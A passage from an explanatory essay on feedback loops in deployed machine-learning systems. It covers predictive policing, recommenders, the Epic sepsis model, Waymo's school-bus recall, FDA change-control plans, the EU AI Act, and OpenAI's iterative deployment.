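*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes a related point about people whom experts refuse so readily that they never enter the labelled data. Weighting can't correct for them, for the same reason that it can't correct for posts a feed never shows. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) instead uses the experts' own decisions as labels in cases where they would agree. One of its examples is a child-protection hotline, whose staff learn the outcomes only of cases they take further. In simulations with such missing outcomes, the method did better than the alternatives except in its known failure mode. But if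 all the staff share a mistaken belief, the model will learn it too.

### Five types of feedback loop

A system's decisions can change more than its training data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five types of feedback loop by what the decision affects.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
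| Sampling | Who uses the system or applies to it | People whose accents a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | An employer sees only how the people it hired perform |
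| Outcome | The outcome that the system predicted | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

The refused applicant illustrates the model loop, but lending can involve all five loops. For example, a refusal may discourage similar people from applying, and a high interest rate can push an approved borrower into the default that the lender predicted.

These loops can correct errors as well as worsen them. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a recommender initially underestimated one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its recommendations brought in accurate new information about those users, and the error disappeared. In another simulation, users left the platform if they got no recommendation, and newcomers tended to resemble the people already there. The group that was less interested at the start shrank from 504 of the 1,000 users to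 89. As users left, the platform lost data that could have improved its recommendations for people like them.

### Predictive policing

Police forces have used software to predict where crime will happen and to decide where to send patrols. Officers then find crime mostly where the software has sent them, and their reports become its training data. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this model loop using an urn of coloured balls. One officer patrols two areas, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day works like this:

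1. The dispatcher draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, the dispatcher adds another ball of the same colour.

Crimes in the other area add nothing, because no officer is there to find them.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the dispatcher never discovers this. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of the patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If it starts with many balls, the shares stay close to where they began. In the data for Oakland, California, the two areas with the most incidents had 609 and 379. If their true crime rates were equal, the first would get about 62% of the patrols indefinitely.

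When the crime rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, for which the model settles on the second area with probability 1. This is correct as a limit, but such a small difference takes a very long time to matter. If each area starts with one recorded crime, the second area's count grows roughly as the first's to the power 1.1, so the second area typically reaches 90% of the patrols only after billions of recorded crimes. In a real city, the initial records would matter far more than the one-point difference.

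Larger differences have an effect sooner, especially if the software discards old records, because each new record then has more influence. The Oakland simulation used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug offences a day in the two areas, and each old record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first area, but within 1,000 simulated days the model was sending nearly all of them there.

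Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime. A police chief with a different goal might sensibly send everyone to the worst area, but the software's estimate that the other area has almost no crime would still mislead that chief.

Reports from residents reduce the problem, because people can call the police from areas without patrols. If reports and crimes found by patrols count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, the Oakland figures give the first area about 60% of the patrols, only 3 percentage points too many. The loop should therefore be weaker for burglaries, which victims usually report, than for drug offences, which police usually have to discover. But the calculation ignores that residents of some areas are less likely to report crime.

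Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by throwing away records from heavily patrolled areas. Suppose the officer goes to A on 900 days out of 1,000, and finds a crime on 10% of visits to either area. That produces 90 records from A and 10 from B. The dispatcher discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves 9 from each. In general, if $x$ is A's share of the patrols and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the chances of finding a crime, the chances of adding a record on a given day are

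$$x\lambda_A(1-x) \quad\text{for A}, \qquad (1-x)\lambda_B\,x \quad\text{for B}.$$

The ratio between them is $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$, however the dispatcher divides the patrols. This method is closely related to inverse propensity weighting, which search engines can use to correct for position. Ensign and colleagues filtered the input to PredPol, a commercial program, in the same way, and its simulated patrols fluctuated around the correct shares. The method works only if every area gets some patrols and officers are equally likely to notice a given crime in any area. If they search people more aggressively in one area, they will find more crime there on each visit, and discarding records won't correct for that.

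Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a later investigation that found the software had disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Either a feedback loop or biased crime records alone could produce that pattern, so the finding doesn't establish how much the loop contributed.

### Popular products

A shop's recommender can make the same mistake, with much less harm, if it rarely shows a product and then treats the low sales as evidence that nobody wants it.

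*The Diversity Paradox revisited* measured the effect in a simulation based on the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music site. The researchers ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining each one every month, and varied how often users chose from the recommendations. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products sell equally and close to 1 if nearly all sales go to one product. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when customers ignored the recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. Concentration changed much less on Last.fm, where a recommender that suggested items similar to a user's earlier choices brought some obscure artists new listeners.

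At the end of the two years, simulated users who followed recommendations more often had generally spread their choices more evenly, especially on Last.fm. But over time, each user's choices became less varied at every level of reliance on the recommender, even among users who never followed recommendations, so the recommender can't be the only cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of the options they considered were popular or things they had chosen before, which probably explains part of the decline.

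Concentrating recommendations on a few items does little harm to a shopper who sees the same coffee too often, but it can keep an unknown musician from making a career. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how creators who get early attention receive more recommendations, which gives some creators a reason to buy fake engagement. Researchers have proposed many ways to counter such biases, but few have tested them over repeated retraining. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a survey of 127 studies, 115 of which used stored data and never updated the model.

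### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have a similar problem with missing outcomes, and errors there can kill patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that warns staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, but several outside tests found that it performed poorly. Wong, Otles and colleagues published the best-known test in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review, the model identified only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.63, which is lower than previously reported and not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

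Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the gap arose partly because the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that raises its score after the order may look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that used a different type of model, addressed the earlier criticisms, and let each hospital adjust the model to its own patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests. Wong and colleagues then tested both versions on about 227,000 visits at four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at three hospitals around Boston.

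| Test | Version | AUC | Share of positive warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 validation | 1 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, per hospital visit | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, per hospital visit | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, per hospital visit | 2 | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, per prediction | 2 | 0.62 | 4% |

The second version is clearly better, and its results broadly match Epic's. But the usual way of scoring these models overstates their accuracy, because it uses each patient's highest score instead of every score that staff might have to act on. When Tuttle and colleagues scored each prediction separately, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. Old models also remain in use long after better ones appear. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health organisations used the second version and more than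 100 still used the first.

All these tests depend on what doctors did. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had signs of organ failure and a doctor had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If doctors and the model both missed a patient's sepsis and nobody treated it, the patient was counted as not having sepsis, and the model's failure to warn was counted as correct.

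An alert can also create the label that makes it look right. If it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient may count as a sepsis case. During the comparison, doctors saw alerts from the second version but not the first, so any such effect would have favoured the newer model. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated its accuracy, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after it was introduced. The Boston results also suggest the effect was small, since the AUC per visit was still 0.86 even though staff there didn't see the scores. The comparison with Boston is rough because the hospitals differed and the model there had not been adjusted to local patients.

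### Warnings that remove their own labels

A good warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts, which makes it look wrong. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain blood result will have a dangerous complication unless they get treatment. A model warns doctors, who treat all of them, and the treatment prevents three quarters of the complications. If $p_0$ is the risk without treatment, $q$ the share of warnings that doctors act on and $v$ the share of complications that treatment prevents, the records show a risk of

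$$p_0(1-qv) = 0.40 \times (1-0.75) = 0.10.$$

If engineers retrain the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, it learns that the blood result is fairly harmless. If the hospital warns doctors only about risks above 20%, the warnings for these patients will stop. If doctors have come to rely on the warnings, 400 of the next 1,000 such patients will have the complication instead of 100. Later records will show the danger again, but only because 300 more people became seriously ill. If a warning system prevented every complication, all its warnings would look like false alarms in the records.

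In *Hidden risks of machine learning applied to healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) warned that a model can degrade when its predictions affect the data it is later trained on. The direction of the error depends on how the hospital defines the label. If the label records whether the complication occurred, successful treatment prevents a positive label, and the model learns to warn too little. If the label depends on doctors' orders, as in the sepsis tests, false alarms can create positive labels, and the model may learn to warn too much. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, says that retraining can amplify errors and increase false positives.

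This damage is better supported by theory than by evidence from real hospitals. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) said that nobody had yet observed such loops in healthcare. More recently, Wong and colleagues wrote that changes in doctors' behaviour after a model's release are a widely recognised problem in evaluating the model, and that the problem has no standard solution.

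The most direct fix is to record treatments and train the model to predict what would happen without them. This requires data on similar patients who went untreated, which the hospital won't have if every doctor follows the warnings. The hospital could withhold some warnings at random, but patients might die as a result. It would be safer to run a new model at first without showing doctors its warnings, and keep the records from that period for later training. Those records will become less useful as patients and treatments change.

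### Outcomes that take years

Some outcomes do come back as data, but much too late to guide the decisions that depend on them. Shops can wait a week to see whether a click leads to a purchase, but a missed cancer may take years to cause symptoms, and a bank may not know for a decade whether it should have granted a mortgage.

Suppose a hospital group uses software to read 1,000 scans a day, and a fault makes it miss one cancer a day. If every miss came to light immediately, the hospitals would have 20 examples after 20 days. Now suppose a missed cancer takes five years on average to show itself, with the same exponential pattern of delay that Chapelle assumed for purchases. After $t$ years, the expected number of known misses is

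$$365\left[t - 5\left(1-e^{-t/5}\right)\right],$$

which reaches 20 after about nine months. By then the software has read 277,000 scans and missed 277 cancers, 257 of which nobody knows about. If engineers update it every month, most of the known misses come from versions no longer in use. The early cases are also likely to be the fastest-growing cancers, so they give a poor picture of what the software misses. At least the hospitals can read the stored scans again and call patients back, which will help those whose cancers are still treatable.

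Designers often avoid the wait by predicting something they can measure sooner, as video apps do when they use viewing time instead of satisfaction. Baumann describes a widely used American algorithm that was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs but predicted their healthcare costs instead. It favoured white patients over Black patients, and fewer Black patients got the support they needed. A very ill patient who has trouble getting care may have low healthcare costs. If the algorithm gives that patient a low score and the patient gets no extra help, low costs the next year can make the score look correct.

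### Harm to people who aren't users

In a video feed, the person who sees a bad recommendation can also correct it through their behaviour. Many other systems affect people who never use them. A resident can't mark a police patrol as a bad recommendation, and an applicant may not even know that software rejected him.

Official decisions have caused some of the worst harm of this kind. Baumann cites a Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud that disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities, and financially devastated people it wrongly accused. In Australia, a scheme known as "robodebt" miscalculated how much social security recipients owed and demanded repayment. It used a fixed rule that spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year, so someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have earned money while claiming.

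These people could complain, but they often had to find old payslips or prove their innocence first. Some would have paid a false debt because they were frightened or had lost the paperwork. An agency that counts payments as successes will record these errors as correct results. Suppose it sends 1,000 false demands, 700 people pay, and 100 of the other 300 successfully appeal. The agency will record an error rate of 10%, although all 1,000 demands were wrong.

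A/B tests can also miss harm to people who don't use the system. If a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down a residential street, the residents who can no longer cross safely aren't in either test group. To count their delays and injuries, the operator would need data that its users' phones don't supply.

Independent records can reveal such harm. Crash reports, for example, document pedestrians injured in collisions with Waymo's cars, but nobody keeps an equally thorough record of people who were wrongly refused a loan.

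## How medicine, driving and regulators slow or replace the loop

Independent records such as crash reports reveal errors that an operator's own logs miss, but usually only after somebody has been hurt. High-stakes fields therefore try to learn about errors before they reach anyone, or while they can affect only a few people. A feedback loop needs errors that do little harm, happen often enough to measure, show up soon and can be reversed. The methods these fields use restore one or more of those conditions.

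### Simulators and stored cases

In a simulator, a driving program can hit a simulated pedestrian a thousand times in a morning and use up only computer time. Engineers take a real encounter, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, and vary the child's speed, the light and the road surface. Rare errors then occur often enough to study.

A simulator contains only what its builders thought to include. If it covers a share $c$ of a system's risk of failure, fixing every failure it reveals still leaves $1-c$ of that risk. A simulator that covers 95% of the risk can therefore make the system at most 20 times safer, however long it runs.

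Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators because practising them in the air would be dangerous. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In the second crash, the crew tried and failed to adjust the tail by hand, using a wheel in the cockpit. Kitroeff (2019) reported in the *New York Times* that this wheel had been too easy to turn in the MAX simulators. Until Boeing corrected the software after the crashes, a pilot could have practised the procedure perfectly without learning how much force it might take.

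Testing software on stored cases avoids relying on simulated physics. This works better in medicine than in driving because a stored lung scan stays valid whatever the software decides, whereas the drivers in recorded traffic can't react to its decisions. But stored scans come from past patients and scanners, which may differ from current ones, and doctors may have confirmed the diagnosis only for the patients they chose to investigate further.

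### Predicting without acting

A system in shadow mode receives live data and makes predictions, but nobody acts on them. Its developers compare the predictions with what happened. This gives them labels from current patients or traffic, and a wrong prediction does no harm.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 on stored cases but 0.50 on new patients, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model's AUC on new patients was between 0.85 and 0.91. Doctors never saw the bad predictions, so no infant was treated based on them. The Boston hospitals that evaluated Epic's sepsis model have since used the same approach, scoring the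 model without showing staff the results.

Shadow mode can't reveal where the system's own actions would lead. A driving program in shadow mode gets data only from positions that a human driver has steered into. Suppose it makes a mistake in 0.1% of its decisions, and a trip has 100 decisions. The shadow log will show an average of 0.1 mistakes per trip. But once the program is driving, its first mistake may put the car in a position that no human driver would have chosen, where the program is more likely to make another. In the worst case, it gets every later decision wrong too. With $\varepsilon$ as the error rate and $T$ as the number of decisions, the expected number of mistakes is then about

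$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2 = 5,$$

or 50 times as many as the shadow log suggests. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can grow with the square of the trip's length in this way. A real driving program can often recover from a small mistake, so five is an upper estimate, but the shadow log can't show how often it would recover.

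### Waiting between stages

Drug trials, like software releases, start with a few people. This limits harm only if the investigators wait long enough to see how those people react before giving the drug to more. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers at Northwick Park Hospital in London received an antibody called TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes all six were having a severe inflammatory reaction, and they later suffered organ failure, though they all survived. If the doctors had waited two hours after the first dose, they would have injured one man instead of six. European guidance now advises leaving a gap between the first volunteers' doses.

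If $a$ people a day start using a product and its harm takes $D$ days to appear, about $aD$ people will have been exposed before the first warning. Waiting a day between patients keeps that number close to one for a drug that acts within hours, but no practical wait between stages would be long enough for software that misses slow-growing cancers.

### Sharing near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

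The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to learn about mistakes that pilots might otherwise not report. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator, so pilots don't have to admit mistakes to the body that licenses them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty.

Confidentiality encourages people to report errors that would otherwise leave no record, and pooling the reports provides more examples of rare errors. An airline that has one close call of a certain kind every ten years will struggle to see a pattern, but fifty such airlines together will average five a year.

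Because people choose whether to report, nobody can calculate an error rate from the reports. A rise in reports may mean more danger or just more willingness to report it. A report also prevents nothing until someone acts on it, which is the Paxson family's main complaint about the bridge in Hickory.

### Human review

If nobody can undo an error afterwards, a person may still be able to stop it before it takes effect. But a reviewer can also spoil a correct decision. Suppose the system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the reviewer catches a share $c$ of those errors, and the reviewer wrongly overrules a share $f$ of correct decisions. The final error rate is

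$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f.$$

Review helps only if $ec > (1-e)f$, where $e$ is the system's error rate, $c$ is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and $f$ is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. If the system is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors, review helps only if the reviewer spoils less than about 0.7% of its correct decisions. As the system improves, the reviewer has to be more careful. This is a reason to send people only the uncertain cases, as the learners that ask a mentor for help are designed to do.

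Reviewers also tend to trust the machine too much, which is known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%. Because the researchers invented the suggestions, the result doesn't depend on how good AI was in 2023. A more accurate system would mislead radiologists less often, but it would also give them less practice in disagreeing with it.

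### Waymo and the school buses

A fault in Waymo's robotaxis tested most of these methods. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, explains that the combination could cause a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

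The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. The same day, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report of the Atlanta incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that report, but the agency judged earlier cases likely because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

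Waymo later linked 12 police citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. At 2 million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. This low rate helps explain how such a fault could get through a staged release. For example, if 5% of the fleet had run the new software for four weeks first, those cars would have driven 400,000 miles, with a 71% chance of receiving no citations.

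In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, and they traced the cause. On 30 October a company safety committee approved a repair outside the normal release schedule. The cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November, and the last car was repaired 56 days after the first known event. That is slower than rolling back a video feed. Waymo didn't explain in its filing why it repaired the new release instead of restoring the old one.

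#### A recall after the repair

By 20 November, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations with cameras on its own buses and had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. In an email, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). A district spokesman told CBS News that the company had refused to stop (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

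Waymo decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on 10 December. The cars had all received the new software by then, so the recall changed nothing in them. But it put Waymo's claim that it had repaired a defect on the public record, and the regulator could check that claim.

Austin was already disputing it. The district had recorded a 20th citation by 1 December, two weeks after the repair was complete. In early December it lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin in a statement that it had collected data on various light patterns and conditions (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The district counted another two or three violations after the test, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally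 Pass School Buses*. Like any simulation, the test could include only conditions its organisers had thought of.

One of the January violations resulted from a human error that no light pattern would have revealed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

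Five human drivers passed the same bus illegally. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars did better around school buses than people. He also said human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. Waymo's cars may do better, but the totals don't show it, because there are far more human drivers than Waymos. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group met.

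The August release may not explain all the earlier violations either. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of these happened before the August software was in use, the fault had another cause as well.

#### Did the repair work?

NHTSA reopened the question in November 2026 with a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covered 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the repair complete. Austin's early figures don't show this pattern, with 19 violations by 20 November 2025 and at least four more by late January. NHTSA's count must therefore include many later incidents or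 incidents in other cities, or leave out some of Austin's early ones.

Waymo replied, in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is fairly good evidence of progress. At the earlier rate of about two a month, Waymo would have expected eight citations in the four full months of school since then, and the chance of receiving none would be about 1 in 3,000. But this calculation assumes that police kept issuing citations as before and that the cars met as many school buses. The lack of citations also suggests that later changes fixed a problem the November repair had not.

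Regulators can act faster when they control permission to drive. That same month, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars had entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide while it worked on a remedy. The Austin school district had no power to bar the cars and could only make requests of Waymo.

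### Changing a medical device under a plan

Waymo can change its software and tell the regulator about a defect later. In contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission before a maker changes a medical device already on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This requirement suits a hip implant better than a model that could improve with each month's data.

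In 2019 the FDA proposed a way around the problem, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress authorised it in 2022. The maker describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical software, lists what the plan must contain:

1. A description of the modifications the maker intends to make.
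2. A protocol for developing and testing each one, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

The company can then make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the current rules. A plan might, for example, let a company retrain its scan reader on images from a new brand of scanner, but the company would still need a new submission to use the software for a different disease. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change falls outside the plan.

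Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the program identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it clears). The developers tested the new version only on patients whose data they had not used for training. They also checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

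The fixed targets protect against gradual decline. If a maker compared each version only with the one before and accepted a loss of up to one percentage point each time, ten updates could add up to a loss of ten points. Fibresolve can't fall below its original pass mark this way, as long as the test set still resembles the patients it is used on.

Few makers have used the option. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA later published its final guidance, but Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that most makers still weren't using plans, which researchers called a "missed opportunity".

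One reason may be that makers don't always know, when they apply, what they will later change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, an analysis of European plans to introduce the same mechanism, says developers of innovative devices often have this problem. It adds that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead makers in Europe to sell a model that never changes.

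A plan also catches only the failures its tests cover. Waymo's August release changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, and a plan for driving software would probably have allowed that change. The tests would have revealed the fault only if they had included enough stopped school buses. The FDA has therefore also turned to monitoring devices after release. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the agency's 2025 draft guidance discusses monitoring plans to detect when a device's data have drifted.

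### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops directly. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, for judging creditworthiness and for many medical devices. These duties don't cover ordinary video recommenders, and they mostly don't cover driverless cars, because the EU regulates those through its vehicle approval rules.

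Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take measures against any such loops that remain. The article doesn't specify which measures. A loop of this kind clearly arises when a lender's model learns only from the loans it approved. It is less clear whether "continue to learn" covers a model that engineers retrain every few months and release as a new version, although the loop works the same way.

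Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to write a monitoring plan. The provider must then actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from the organisations that use it. This should reveal errors recorded outside the provider's own logs, for example in complaints to a hospital, but it can't reveal errors that leave no record, such as most wrongly refused loans.

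Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to national authorities. They normally have 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For medical devices, providers must report only the fundamental rights breaches under the article, because device law already has its own system for reporting injuries.

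The definition covers incidents that lead to harm, so it leaves out near misses. Under the same rule in aviation, no one would have had to report the United crew's escape in 1974. A provider that follows Article 72 well may find its own near misses, but Article 73 does not require it to share them with competitors whose systems might have the same fault.

None of this has yet been tested on high-risk systems. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The AI Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. This gives a company a reason to keep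 an old model unchanged even if it has a better one.

The Act has a counterpart to the FDA's plans. A change that the provider specified in its original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't trigger a new assessment.

### The cost of delay

Delaying an improvement also harms people. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they simulated, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. Cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent some deaths at once and keep improving while in use.

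The objection is stronger still because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a regulator had not held back a good device for a year. Patients injured by a dangerous device that it approved can be identified, and they can sue. A regulator that learns only from visible errors will therefore become too cautious. A lender has the same problem, because it never finds out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

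The request that Waymo pause during school hours in Austin shows how hard the choice can be. Judging by its crash record, Waymo has about 0.2 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles than human drivers would. Suppose the pause had shifted a million miles of driving to humans and prevented 20 illegal passes. It would have been worthwhile only if at least 1% of those passes would have seriously injured someone. At that rate, the 10,000 violations a year by Austin's human drivers would have caused 100 serious injuries, which would have been hard for the city to overlook. On these numbers, the pause would have done more harm than good.

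But nobody knew in November why the violations were continuing, and every car in the fleet ran the same software. A passing Waymo might also have been more dangerous than a passing human driver, and the children at the bus stop gained little from Waymo's safer driving elsewhere in the city. Instead of a full pause, Waymo could have kept its cars off streets with bus stops during those hours, which would have moved far fewer miles to human drivers.

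Releasing self-driving cars too early can also delay their benefits. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. If Cruise's cars would eventually have saved lives, the loss of those lives should count against releasing the cars too early. Kalra and Groves' comparison favours early release less if one bad crash can end a programme.

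How long a review should take depends largely on how long a bad update would otherwise stay in use. Suppose an update has a probability $g$ of preventing $s$ deaths a month and a probability $q$ of causing $k$ deaths a month. A review takes $D$ months and catches every harmful update. Without it, a harmful update stays in use for $T$ months before anyone notices. The review saves more lives than it costs if

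$$q\,k\,T > g\,s\,D.$$

Almarie and colleagues found that the FDA took a median of 162 days, or 5.3 months, to authorise a new AI device in 2024. Suppose an update takes as long to review, and has a 90% chance of preventing one death a month and a 10% chance of causing one death a month. The review is then worth the wait only if a harmful update would otherwise go unnoticed for more than four years. That is plausible for software that misses slow-growing cancers, but not for an alarm whose failures nurses would notice within a week. If a plan agreed in advance cut the wait to one month of testing, and the testing caught as many faults, the four-year threshold would fall to nine months.

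## Whether AI laboratories can learn from deployment as recommenders do

The FDA can hold back a faulty update to a medical device, but no American regulator has to approve a new chatbot. AI laboratories therefore decide for themselves how much evidence to gather before a release and how much to gather afterwards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has argued publicly for gathering a good deal of it afterwards. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, it releases successive AI systems to the public partly to learn from their use how to make them safe.

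### OpenAI's case

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT‑2, an early language model, because it feared what people would do with it. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, calls that worry misplaced but says it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out".

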